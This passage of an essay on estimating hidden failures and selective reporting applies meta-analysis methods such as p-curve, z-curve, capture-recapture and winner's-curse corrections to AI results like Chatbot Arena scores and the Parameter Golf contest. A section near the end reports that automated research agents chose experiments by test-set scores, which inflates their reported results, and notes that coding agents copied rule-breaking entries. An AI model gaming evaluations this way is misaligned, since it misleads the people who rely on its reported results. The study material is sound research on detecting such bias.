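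| Andrews and Kasy, replications | Original and replication measure the same effect | Depends only on the original result |
| Andrews and Kasy, standard errors | True effects are unrelated to precision | Depends only on the z-score |

Selection models don't work on lists of solved problems because these lists have no continuous outcome, apart from measures such as the cost or length of a proof, which provide little information about the failed attempts. The NanoGPT speedrun is more promising because its outcome is a training time, and contestants can estimate the standard error by running the same code repeatedly. The reporting rule is also unusually clear, since an entry must beat the current record. The threshold moves with every new record, but an analyst who knows each threshold can allow for that.

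Even so, records alone are very weak evidence about the failures. Suppose that the effects of attempted changes follow a bell curve, and that the average change makes training 2 per cent slower, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. About 2.3 per cent of attempts would then set a record, by an average margin of 0.37 points. If the average change instead made training 3 per cent slower, with a standard deviation of 1.17 points, only 0.5 per cent would set a record, but by the same average margin. The spread of the margins would differ by about 2 per cent, which is far too little to detect in the contest's 77 records, so we could not tell apart two hit rates that differ by a factor of four. Moss and De Bin describe a related weakness in one-sided selection models, for which no method can guarantee a finite confidence interval for the average effect and its spread.

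Benchmark scores have known standard errors, which depend mainly on the number of problems. A score of 50 per cent has a standard error of 10 points on 25 problems and 2.5 points on 400. Andrews and Kasy's second method assumes that precision is unrelated to difficulty, but in benchmarks the two are related. Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark is much smaller than the collection from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, and models score far lower on it because its conjectures are harder. An analyst who attributed this pattern to selective reporting would be wrong, since Epoch published both sets of scores.

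Some failures do become public, such as those in Prime Intellect's logs. To estimate a weight, an analyst would need many such failures, released under a consistent rule. But developers change what they report. OpenAI, for example, gave a rough total of attempts for its October results but not for its August ones. As models improve, developers may also stop announcing minor results they would have publicised a year earlier. A selection model fitted to results from before and after such a change would mix changes in reporting with changes in ability. Simulations show that selection models can fail badly when their assumptions are wrong.

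### A bound that needs only the share reported

Copas and Jackson avoided estimating the weights altogether. They asked how large the bias could be if the analyst knows only what share of the studies became public. Henmi, Copas and Eguchi (2006), in *Confidence Intervals and P-values for Meta Analysis with Publication Bias*, restate the result. If *n* studies are public and *m* are not, the share reported is *s* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *m*), and

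|bias| ≤ σ̄ × φ(Φ⁻¹(*s*)) ÷ *s*.

Here Φ⁻¹(*s*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *s* of the area to its left, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. The factor σ̄ is a typical standard deviation of the results, equal to the sum of 1/σ over all the reported studies divided by the sum of 1/σ². Each σ combines the study's own standard error with the real variation between studies. The only assumption about reporting is that large studies are, on average, at least as likely to become public as small ones.

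When all studies are equally precise, the bound corresponds to the worst case, in which researchers report only their best results. The bias in standard deviations is then φ(Φ⁻¹(*s*)) ÷ *s*, the average of the top share *s* of a standard bell curve. The maximum bias is 0.2 standard deviations if 90 per cent of studies are public, 0.8 if half are, 1.75 if a tenth are and 2.67 if one in a hundred is.

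Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes to its training code and publishes the 20 it likes best, which have an average speed-up of 5 per cent. It discloses the total of 100 but nothing about the other 80. If the results of all 100 changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the factor for *s* = 0.2 is 1.40, and selection can have raised the average by at most 2.8 points. The average speed-up across all 100 changes was therefore at least 2.2 per cent.

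An outsider doesn't know that the standard deviation is 2 points and would underestimate it from the published results. If the laboratory published only its best 20 results, their standard deviation would be only about 0.9 points. Using that figure, an analyst would put the maximum bias at 1.3 points and conclude that the true average was at least 3.7 per cent, when it was really 2.2. The laboratory would have to disclose the standard deviation of all its results along with the total number.

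Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, that the bound's assumption covers the Copas model but can fail when reporting depends on statistical significance. A larger study is more likely to reach significance if the treatment works, but if the treatment does harm, a small study is more likely to appear beneficial by luck, and so can be more likely to be reported. Their wider bound allows the effect of study size on reporting to reverse in this way at some value of the true effect. It has no simple formula, so they simulate many possible results and have a computer search for the reporting rule that produces the largest bias.

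They compared the bounds in simulated meta-analyses of 25 studies, half of them unreported. In two set-ups where reporting depended on significance, the true bias exceeded the original bound in 94 and 69 per cent of cases, and the wider bound in 2 and 0.1 per cent. The original bound probably failed in some of these cases because it underestimated the spread, since it did much better in other simulations where the true effects varied less. The wider bound was typically 1.3 to 3.9 times as wide as the original. When only a tenth of the studies were reported, the wider bound failed in 49 and 26 per cent of cases. A tenth is close to the share of OpenAI's October problems that led to a published result.

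Neither bound applies to a plain list of wins and failures, which doesn't follow a bell curve. But knowing the total number of attempts is even more useful there. If the developer with 60 wins and 10 failures revealed that it had made 1,000 attempts, the hit rate could be anywhere from 6 to 99 per cent. If it also confirmed that it had reported every win, the rate would be exactly 6 per cent, and the analyst wouldn't need a selection model.

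## Methods that use only the successes

Selection models such as step functions need at least some reported failures. Other methods discard even the reported failures, because nobody knows why those few became public, and rely on how far the successes lie beyond the threshold. Suppose a school lists only the pupils who cleared 1.20 metres in the high jump, with their best heights. If most cleared it by a centimetre or two, many other pupils probably fell just short, but if most cleared 1.40, there were probably few failures at 1.20.

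### Hedges's truncated likelihood

Hedges (1984), in *Estimation of Effect Size under Nonrandom Sampling*, considered research in which an effect is reported only if it is statistically significant. The reported effects are then too large on average. Hedges derived their exact distribution for any given true effect, and used it to estimate the true effect as the value that makes the reported results most probable.

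The idea is easiest to see with z-scores. Suppose the scores of all studies follow a bell curve with average μ and a standard deviation of 1, and that only scores above 1.96 become public. The density of a published score *z* is then

φ(*z* − μ) ÷ (1 − Φ(1.96 − μ)).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(*x*) is the share of its area to the left of *x*. The denominator is the share of all studies that pass the threshold. Dividing by it gives the distribution of scores among published studies alone, so the analyst needs no data on the unpublished ones. The best estimate of μ is the value at which the predicted average of the published scores equals the observed average.

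| True average (μ) | Average published score | Share of studies published | Hidden studies per published one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.34 | 2.5% | 39 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 17% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 52% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.27 | 85% | 0.2 |

Suppose three published studies have z-scores of 2.1, 2.5 and 3.1, which average 2.57. That average matches a μ of about 1.3, at which 26 per cent of studies pass the threshold. By this estimate, about 11 studies were run, of which eight went unreported.

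Three studies are far too few for a reliable answer, and even ten would not be enough. If μ falls from 1 to 0, the average published score drops by only 0.15, but the number of hidden studies rises eightfold. The average of ten published scores has a standard error of 0.11 to 0.14, so it can barely distinguish the two cases.

### P-curve and p-uniform

Psychologists developed two similar methods three decades later. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced p-curve in 2014, mainly to test whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of significant findings. Significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if no study has a real effect, but cluster near zero if there are real effects. P-curve divides each p-value by 0.05 to get the chance that a significant result would be at least that strong if there were no real effect, then combines these chances into one overall test.

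For the three studies above, the chances are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. The current version of p-curve combines them into a p-value of 0.14, which is too high to rule out that all three effects are zero.

P-uniform, which van Assen, van Aert and Wicherts introduced in 2015, uses the same reasoning to estimate the effect's size. The analyst tries different values of μ and recalculates the chances for each. At the right value, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of one half. For the three studies, the average is one half when μ is about 1.5, which implies that 31 per cent of studies pass the threshold and that six or seven are hidden. A version of p-curve also estimates effects by finding the value that spreads the chances most evenly, but it measures evenness differently.

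McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2016) point out in *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* that p-curve and p-uniform give slightly different answers from Hedges's method because they fit the same model in another way. All three assume that only significant results become public and that every study has the same true effect. In simulations where both assumptions held, p-curve and p-uniform did reasonably well, but Hedges's method did better. The estimate is less precise if some non-significant results are public and get discarded, and it is biased if the true effects differ between studies. McShane and colleagues consider both assumptions nearly always false in behavioural research and recommend using selection methods mainly to see how the answer changes under different assumptions.

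The number of hidden studies also depends on how the researchers got past the threshold. Moss and De Bin describe an imaginary researcher, Bob, who never hides a study but manipulates each one until it is significant. If Bob always aims for 0.05 and all his studies have the same true effect, his published results have exactly the distribution in Hedges's formula. An analyst would infer many unreported failures, although Bob hid none.

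#### The dispute over p-curve

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend that nobody use the p-curve tests. In one of their examples, three studies have z-scores of 4, 3.4 and 1.964. The p-curve p-value is 0.048, low enough for the set to count as having "evidential value", but rounding the last score to 1.96 raises it to 0.198, which is too high. This happens because p-curve's developers changed the method in 2015 to convert each chance to a point on the bell curve before adding them up. A result exactly at the threshold has a chance of 1, which corresponds to infinity, so one result close enough to the threshold can cancel any amount of evidence from the others.

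Morey and Davis-Stober also prove that p-curve's test is "inadmissible", meaning that some other test is at least as good in every situation and better in some. Because p-curve runs a second test on p-values below 0.025, strengthening the evidence from one study can change the verdict from positive to negative and back. Even a correct positive verdict shows only that at least one study has a real effect, but users often take it to mean that the whole set is sound. About 84 per cent of the published p-curve analyses that Morey and Davis-Stober reviewed gave a positive verdict.

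Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, replied before their paper appeared in the journal. He agreed that p-curve can behave in these ways, but argued that the examples were too extreme to reflect how it performs in practice. In his simulations of about ten studies each, making every p-value slightly lower reversed a positive verdict in at most 2.8 per cent of cases. Adding a study with a p-value of 0.04988 reduced the test's power by at most 5 percentage points. He noted that p-curve's software already shows how the verdict changes without the most extreme results. He also defended the 2015 change, arguing that a single extremely low p-value may come from an error or fraud, whereas several moderately low ones are harder to explain that way.

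Whether p-curve can handle studies with different chances of success matters more for AI, because research problems vary so much in difficulty. According to *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026), a post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, p-curve predicted that 91 per cent of the replications in a large psychology project would succeed, but only 36 per cent did. Simonsohn found that p-curve was off by about one percentage point in simulations with widely varying studies, and he attributes the larger errors to outliers with a success rate of 99 per cent or more. Even on his account, p-curve would be risky for AI, where such outliers occur. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures on every run and most of the others on none.

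The main p-curve test is also unnecessary in mathematics. It checks whether every success could be a false positive, and a formal proof already rules that out. The test might still be useful for training speed records, where a lucky timing can look like an improvement.

### Z-curve and the expected discovery rate

Bartoš and Schimmack (2022), in *Z-curve 2.0*, allow the chance of success to differ between studies. They treat the studies as a mixture of seven groups, with average z-scores of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6. The lowest group has no effect, and 5 per cent of its studies are significant by luck. The chances of significance are 17, 50, 85 and 98 per cent in the next four groups, and almost 100 per cent in the last two.

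Each group's scores are distributed differently above the significance threshold of 1.96. Scores from the weaker groups cluster just above it, while scores from the stronger groups peak well beyond it. The method finds the mixture of groups that best fits the published significant scores, then extends each group's curve below the threshold to estimate the missing scores.

The main result is the expected discovery rate, the average chance of significance across all the studies researchers conducted, including the unreported ones. This is the hit rate if a hit means a significant result. Bartoš and Schimmack give the example of 100 studies that always succeed and 100 studies of effects that don't exist, five of which succeed by luck. The discovery rate is 105 in 200, or 52.5 per cent. If 50 of the 95 failures go unreported, readers see 105 successes in 150 studies, or 70 per cent.

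The discovery rate, *D*, also gives the number of failures. As in the fail-safe calculation for hit rates, *n* successes imply about *n* × (1 − *D*) ÷ *D* failures. At a rate of 52.5 per cent, 105 successes imply about 95 failures. Of these, 45 are public, so about 50 are missing. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) likewise proposes reporting the expected number of missing studies alongside the discovery rate.

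Z-curve also estimates an expected replication rate, the share of published successes that would succeed again if the studies were repeated exactly. In the same example it is about 95 per cent, because nearly all the successes came from studies that always succeed. A high replication rate can therefore occur alongside a much lower discovery rate.

The discovery rate is much harder to estimate than the replication rate. Suppose that 90 of 100 significant results come from the group with a 50 per cent chance of success, and ten from the group with a 5 per cent chance. The 90 represent 180 studies and the ten represent 200, so the discovery rate is 100 in 380, or 26 per cent. If the computer wrongly assigns the ten to the stronger group, the estimated total falls to 200 studies and the discovery rate rises to 50 per cent. The same mistake would raise the replication rate only from about 45 to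 50 per cent.

#### How many successes z-curve needs

The statistician Erik van Zwet demonstrated this problem with simulations in *Concerns about the z-curve method* (2026). Each simulation had 100 studies, of which 25 had no effect and the other 75 each had a 98 per cent chance of a significant result. On average, the 25 studies without an effect produce only 1.25 significant results, which are hard to detect among about 74 others. In 40 of 100 simulations, z-curve found no sign of the 25 studies. Its 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true discovery rate in only 65 of the 100 simulations.

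Schimmack replied that real collections of studies rarely look like this, and that the significant results contained too little information for any method to succeed. According to *More concerns about the z-curve method* (van Zwet, 2026), he also proposed that analysts ignore the interval if the curve slopes upwards at the threshold, because many strong results to the right can then hide the weak ones. Bartoš largely accepted the criticism and said he had designed the tool for much larger collections.

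In *Once more about the z-curve method*, Van Zwet (2026) then tried a mixture of studies that both developers accepted as realistic. Half of the studies had no effect, and the rest had weak to fairly strong ones. The true discovery rate was 25 per cent, but with about 25 significant results per simulation, z-curve's estimates averaged 35 per cent. An analyst using that average would infer 46 failures instead of 75. Bartoš added a warning to the software for collections with fewer than 300 significant results, but Schimmack considers 50 sufficient. When a commenter repeated the simulation with about 73 significant results, z-curve's intervals contained the true rate about 95 per cent of the time.

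The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. In *Concerns About Z-Curve* (Replication Index, 2026), Schimmack points out that van Zwet's simulations challenge only inferences about unpublished studies, not the replication rate. His *On the Interpretation of Z-Curve Coverage in An Extreme Simulation Scenario* (Replication Index, 2026) accepts that truncated data only weakly identify some quantities in extreme cases. But anyone who wants a hit rate needs the inference about unpublished studies. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) adds that z-curve's developers say little about its formal assumptions, and that its method of calculating intervals can sometimes make them too narrow.

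Even a large collection of successes may not show whether failures are missing. Schimmack simulated a literature in which half of the non-significant results were missing. With over 2,000 significant results, z-curve estimated that selection had raised the visible success rate by 13 percentage points, but the 90 per cent interval ran from −5 to +20. He still prefers z-curve to step-function models, whose intervals contained the true amount of bias only about half the time in his simulations.

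Z-curve also assumes that researchers publish all significant results with equal probability, regardless of effect size. Pek and colleagues showed in 2025 that its estimates can be biased if researchers also hold back significant results with small effects, as Replication Index acknowledges. The remaining successes then appear to come from stronger studies, which raises the estimated discovery rate. AI developers who announce impressive results and leave out minor ones would cause the same error.

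### What could replace the p-value?

To use any of these methods on AI research, an analyst needs a number for each success that shows how close it came to failing, not just a record that the problem was solved.

On a leaderboard, the obvious evidence to use is the margin by which an entry beat the previous record. With the bell curves assumed earlier for the NanoGPT speedrun, margins could barely distinguish hit rates that differed by a factor of four. With some other distributions, margins contain no information about the failures. Suppose the improvements contestants achieve follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.5 per cent. If an entry needs an improvement of 1 per cent to set a record, 13.5 per cent of attempts succeed, and if it needs 2 per cent, only 1.8 per cent do. The successful entries' margins have the same distribution in both cases, with an average of 0.5 per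 cent.

Z-scores are more informative because, by statistical theory, a study's score varies around its true value with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the topic. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for the quality of ideas in a speedrun.

An analyst could divide each record's margin by the random variation in training time between identical runs to get a z-score. Z-curve might then estimate how often the same code would beat the record again, and how many similar entries missed it through bad luck. But it couldn't count the ideas that made training much slower, because those would never have beaten the record by luck.

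In mathematics, an AI model may try a thousand conjectures far beyond its ability without getting one formal proof accepted, so these attempts leave no trace among the successes. Studies of effects that don't exist, by contrast, still produce false positives 5 per cent of the time, and z-curve uses these to estimate how many such studies there were. Z-curve assumes that every group of studies has a success rate of at least 5 per cent, so it can never infer more than 20 attempts per success.

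### Repeat runs on five conjectures

How often a model solves the same problem in repeated runs is a better substitute for the p-value. A problem it solves in one of three runs is like a barely significant result, since the model could easily have missed it, while a problem it solves in six of six is like a result far past the significance threshold.

Astra resolved five conjectures, succeeding in two of four runs on problem 1, all six on problem 74, all four on problem 126, and one of three on each of problems 548 and 571. If Adamczewski and Bloom had published only these counts, a reader would see 14 successes in 20 runs, or 70 per cent.

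The reader might suspect that 70 per cent is too high, because a conjecture had to be solved at least once to appear on the list. The equivalent of Hedges's correction is the zero-truncated binomial distribution. If every run has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of *x* successes in *n* runs, given at least one, is

C(*n*, *x*) × *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*) ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*),

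where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* of the *n* runs succeed. As in Hedges's formula, the denominator is the chance of appearing on the list at all. The best estimate of *p* is the value at which the expected number of successes on the five conjectures equals 14, which is 69.1 per cent.

| | Estimate from the five counts | Epoch's full record |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per run | 69% | about 7% |
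| Conjectures tried | 5.1 | 68 |
| Conjectures never solved | 0.1 | 63 |

The correction is tiny because a model with a 69 per cent chance of success on every run would fail three times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so the formula implies that hardly any conjectures are missing from the list. Yet Astra failed all 172 runs on 56 other conjectures. If its chance of success had been 69 per cent on each run, the probability of that would be less than 1 in 10^87.

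The assumption of a common chance is therefore badly wrong, but a reader who sees only the successes could not easily tell. A rough chi-square test on the five counts gives a p-value of about 0.06, which would not reject a common chance at the usual 0.05 level.

#### Allowing the chance to vary

Letting each conjecture have its own chance of success, as z-curve does for studies, leads to the opposite problem. Suppose the model solved a conjecture in one of three runs. If the chance of success was one third per run, the probability of exactly one success, given at least one, is 63 per cent. A chance of 1 per cent per run fits the count better, because a second success would be very unlikely and the probability rises to 99 per cent.

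But a conjecture with a 1 per cent chance per run has only a 3 per cent chance of making the list after three runs, so each one on the list represents about 34 that the model tried. If problems 548 and 571 were both of this kind, Astra would have missed about 65 similar conjectures. The actual total of 63 unsolved conjectures is close to this only by coincidence. A chance of 0.1 per cent fits the successes slightly better still and implies about 665 missed conjectures. As the assumed chance approaches zero, the fit keeps improving and the implied number of missed conjectures grows without limit.

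The five counts are therefore compatible with almost no missing conjectures or with hundreds. More repeats would narrow the range for conjectures with a moderate chance of success. For example, if Astra solved problem 548 in 30 of 100 runs, that would rule out a 1 per cent chance of success.

### How many solvable problems did Astra miss?

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in a wood. In a capture-recapture study, they trap animals on several nights, mark them and release them. They have probably seen nearly the whole population if they catch most of the marked animals many times, but they have probably missed many animals if they catch most of the marked ones only once.

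Anne Chao, a statistician, devised a simple estimate for such data. Let *f*₁ be the number of animals caught exactly once and *f*₂ the number caught exactly twice. The estimated number never caught is

*f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂).

The formula follows from a model in which the number of times each animal enters a trap has a Poisson distribution, whose average, λ, can differ between animals. An animal's chances of being caught zero, one and two times are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. For a single animal, the square of the middle chance equals twice the product of the other two. When λ varies between animals, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square of the expected number caught once (*f*₁) is at most twice the product of the expected numbers caught twice and never caught. The formula therefore estimates a minimum for the number never caught, rather than the most likely number.

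For Astra, the conjectures are the animals and each successful run is a capture. Astra solved two conjectures exactly once (548 and 571) and one exactly twice (problem 1), so *f*₁ is 2 and *f*₂ is 1. The estimate is that Astra missed 2² ÷ 2 = 2 solvable conjectures, which would bring the number it could solve to about seven.

This estimate is very fragile. If Astra had solved problem 1 only once, *f*₂ would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. A common variant for small samples, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) ÷ (2(*f*₂ + 1)), gives 0.5 instead of 2. The Poisson model is also a poor match for so few runs. Adjusting for three or four runs per conjecture lowers the estimate from 2 to between 1.3 and 1.5.

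The runs also differed in number, budget and set-up, and the size of the budget matters. All ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, while the four solutions to the other three conjectures cost between $363 and $1,384. If every run had stopped at $300, no conjecture would have had exactly one or two successes, and the counts would have provided no evidence that Astra could solve any more, even though it solved three more with larger budgets.

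Chao's formula estimates how many problems the model could solve but happened to miss. It does not count problems the model tried but had no realistic chance of solving. If Astra could solve about seven of the 68 conjectures, the formula leaves out the other 61 or so, which were out of Astra's reach with the budgets Epoch used.

A reader with only the five counts could estimate the two missed conjectures but could not learn about the other 61. Treating seven as the number of conjectures tried would give a hit rate of five in seven, or 71 per cent. The actual rate was five in 68, or 7.4 per cent.

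## Reporting the best of many tries

A list of the five conjectures that Astra resolved would leave out the 63 that it didn't. It would also leave out the six runs, out of 20, in which Astra failed on those five. Epoch published those failures, but developers who announce a result rarely say how many tries they discarded before getting it.

In mathematics, unreported failed tries make a result look like it took less work than it did, but the proof is still valid. When the result is a measurement, such as a benchmark score or a training time, the reported number itself is also too good, because the developer reports the best try, which was probably lucky.

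### The winner's curse

Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. Imagine that 27 equally able students sit an exam and their marks differ only by luck, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The top mark will be about 70 on average. If the student who got it sits a second exam, their expected mark is 60.

To calculate the overestimate for *k* equally good candidates, express each result as a number of standard deviations above the average, and assume that luck follows a bell curve. One result falls below *x* with probability Φ(*x*), so all *k* results fall below *x* with probability Φ(*x*)^*k*. The average of the best result is therefore

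∫ *x* × *k* × φ(*x*) × Φ(*x*)^(*k* − 1) d*x*.

| Candidates (*k*) | Average of the best result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The first few tries raise the expected best result the most. Going from one try to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. An agent that gets ten tries can therefore look much better than an equally good person who gets one.

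### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores, with a 400-point lead meaning 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that developers could test several unreleased variants of a model there and make only the best one public. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons and asked the anonymous models who had built them. They identified 27 variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

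After *n* votes, a score has a standard error of about 347 ÷ √*n*, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If Meta's 27 variants were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues approximate this average as √(2 ln *k*) standard errors for *k* variants, which gives 16 points.

Real variants differ in quality, and the dispute that followed was mostly about how to treat those differences. When Singh and colleagues gave the variants in their simulation different true scores, the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. Their paper also reports 100 points from ten variants, but the appendix supports the 50-point figure. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, with identical variants,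 found a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, compared with 14 from the formula above. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the researchers' simulation mixes luck with the benefit of finding a better model, and that a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

Suppose a developer tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues. If each variant gets 3,000 votes, the top score will be about 47 points above the average variant's. About 43 of those points are a real difference in quality that would persist in later votes, and only 4 are luck. LMArena is therefore right that the winner's score would be a fairly accurate measure of the winner, but it would greatly overstate the quality of the developer's typical variant. Singh and colleagues point out that a rival who submitted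 one model could rank lower even if its models were better on average.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, which is true. The intervals are about 21 points either way, so identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The gap also shows that chance can move a model past four competitors. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time.

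LMArena said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants. Arena's later policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows this, and the site shares the results of anonymous tests only with the developer. It marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. These new votes are free of the winner's curse, but if the site averages them with the earlier ones, the error shrinks gradually. An overestimate of 13 points after 3,000 votes would still be about 8 points after 2,000 new ones. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score, which would also show readers how many variants a developer had tried.

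### AI systems that choose which experiment to report

AI systems that run their own experiments can produce the same bias without anyone intending it. Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train versions of a model on the first, choose between them using the second (the validation set), and measure the chosen version once on the third (the test set). The test set works like the student's second exam. If researchers use test scores to choose the version, those scores are no longer a fresh measurement.

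Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, checked whether two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, make this mistake. Both systems plan experiments, run them and write papers. The researchers invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the underlying language models could not have seen it in training.

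They collected 20 projects and took five candidate experiments from each, chosen so that the ranking from best to worst was the same on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set with only the test scores reversed. Each system picked the most promising candidate ten times from every set in each version, or 200 times per version. A system that ignored the test scores would have made much the same choices in both.

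| Candidate picked | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

AI Scientist-v2 picked the worst candidate about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. The 200 choices came from only 20 projects, so these percentages are less precise than they look, but the shift in how often it picked the worst candidate is too large for that to matter much.

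The experiment shows how the systems choose, but it doesn't measure how much their published scores are inflated. The amount of inflation depends on the size of the test set. With 10,000 test examples, as in this experiment, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so picking the best of five equally good candidates would add less than half a point. With 100 examples, picking the best could add nearly five points.

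Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect selective reporting in 200 projects, half of which had it. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 53.5 per cent of the time, little better than chance, and caught 32 per cent of the faulty projects. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 70 per cent of the time and caught 67 per cent. Averaged over this fault and three others, adding the logs and code raised its accuracy from 51 to 74 per cent.

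The logs helped because they contained the experiments that the paper left out. Even so, the auditor wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the sound projects as faulty. If only one project in ten were faulty, nearly four-fifths of the projects it flagged would be sound.

### Estimating the number of tries from a series of records

On a leaderboard of successive records, the number of records is itself a clue to the number of tries. Suppose that all tries are independent and equally good on average. The first try is a record by default. The second beats it with probability 1/2, the third is the best of three with probability 1/3, and the *k*th is a record with probability 1/*k*. Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, explain that this holds whatever the distribution of results, as long as there are no ties. The analyst therefore doesn't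 have to assume a bell curve. The expected number of records in *n* tries is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.577.

Setting this equal to five gives *n* ≈ 83, the estimated number of tries behind five records. Each further record multiplies the estimate by about 2.7, and for ten records it is about 12,400.

These estimates are extremely uncertain. In 83 tries, the number of records has a standard deviation of 1.8, so three or seven records would be ordinary. With the exact distribution that Godrèche and colleagues give, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of tries behind five records is 7 to about 34,000, so the share of tries that set a record could be anywhere from 0.015 to 71 per cent.

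A long wait since the last record is not very informative. The chance that the first try is still the best after *n* tries is 1/*n*. The average wait for a second record is the sum of these chances over all *n*, which is infinite. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) notes that the average wait for any given later record is also infinite.

The larger problem is that contestants learn from one another. If they all start from the current record and improve on it, a late try can be as likely to succeed as an early one. With a constant chance of success, the average number of records is the number of tries multiplied by that chance. Five records could therefore come from 50 tries with a 10 per cent chance or 500 tries with a 1 per cent chance, and the analyst can't tell which from the number of records alone. For the 77 records of the NanoGPT speedrun, the formula for identical tries gives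 about 10^33 tries, far more than 36 contributors could make in less than two years.

### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf challenge, held in spring 2026, allows a direct check because the entries that set no record are also public. Contestants trained a small language model to predict text as accurately as possible. The code and trained model together had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight graphics processors.

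In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) collected all 2,037 submissions that contestants made on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found valid scores for 1,478 and excluded 48 of these as suspiciously good. Of the remaining 1,430 submissions, 61 (4.3 per cent) were leaderboard entries that OpenAI had verified. Scores were measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058.

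If the 1,430 submissions had been independent tries of equal quality, they would have produced about eight records. OpenAI reports in *What Parameter Golf taught us* that it reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and confirmed that each was a record when submitted. Some of the 61 verified entries may not have been records, but even half of them would be far more than eight. Producing 61 records would take about 10^26 independent tries of equal quality.

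The formula fails here because the submissions were neither independent nor equally good. Many were small changes to the leading entries, and OpenAI praised one contestant for combining improvements from two or three earlier submissions. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that single techniques rarely improved the score by more than 1 per cent, but together they improved it by 13.6 per cent. Most contestants used AI coding agents, which spread good ideas quickly but also copied some high-scoring entries that broke the rules.

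Even this unusually complete record doesn't show how many tries there were, because contestants could run their programs any number of times before submitting. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a group of AI agents working on the same challenge with software that recorded every trial they submitted, so an analyst could count the failures behind each improvement.

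Private runs can also undermine a test of significance. Two runs of the same program score slightly differently, so a new record had to beat the old one by a set margin, with enough runs to reach p < 0.01. Runpod, which supplied computing for the contest, advised that averaging three runs was usually enough. But if a contestant runs a program 20 times and submits the best three runs, their average will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the program's true average. The standard error for three runs chosen in advance is only 0.58 standard deviations, so a program that exactly matches the required score on average would typically appear to beat it with a p-value of about 0.006. Nothing suggests that contestants did this, and OpenAI's own reruns would probably have exposed it.

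### Correcting the winner's score

If a rerun is impossible, an analyst can sometimes correct the winner's score. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) developed methods for doing this when the winner is chosen using uncertain estimates, for example when a job-training programme is picked by its estimated effect on earnings.

When the candidates' random errors are independent, one of their methods amounts to treating the runner-up's score as a threshold. The winner had to exceed that threshold to be selected, so its score comes from a truncated bell curve, as in Hedges's model of significant results. The corrected estimate is the true score at which the winner, if it beat the runner-up, would be equally likely to score above or below its observed score. Suppose the winner scores 1,230 and each score has a standard error of 10 points.

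| Runner-up's score | Winner's corrected score |
|---|---|
| 1,210 | 1,230 |
| 1,220 | 1,227 |
| 1,227 | 1,209 |

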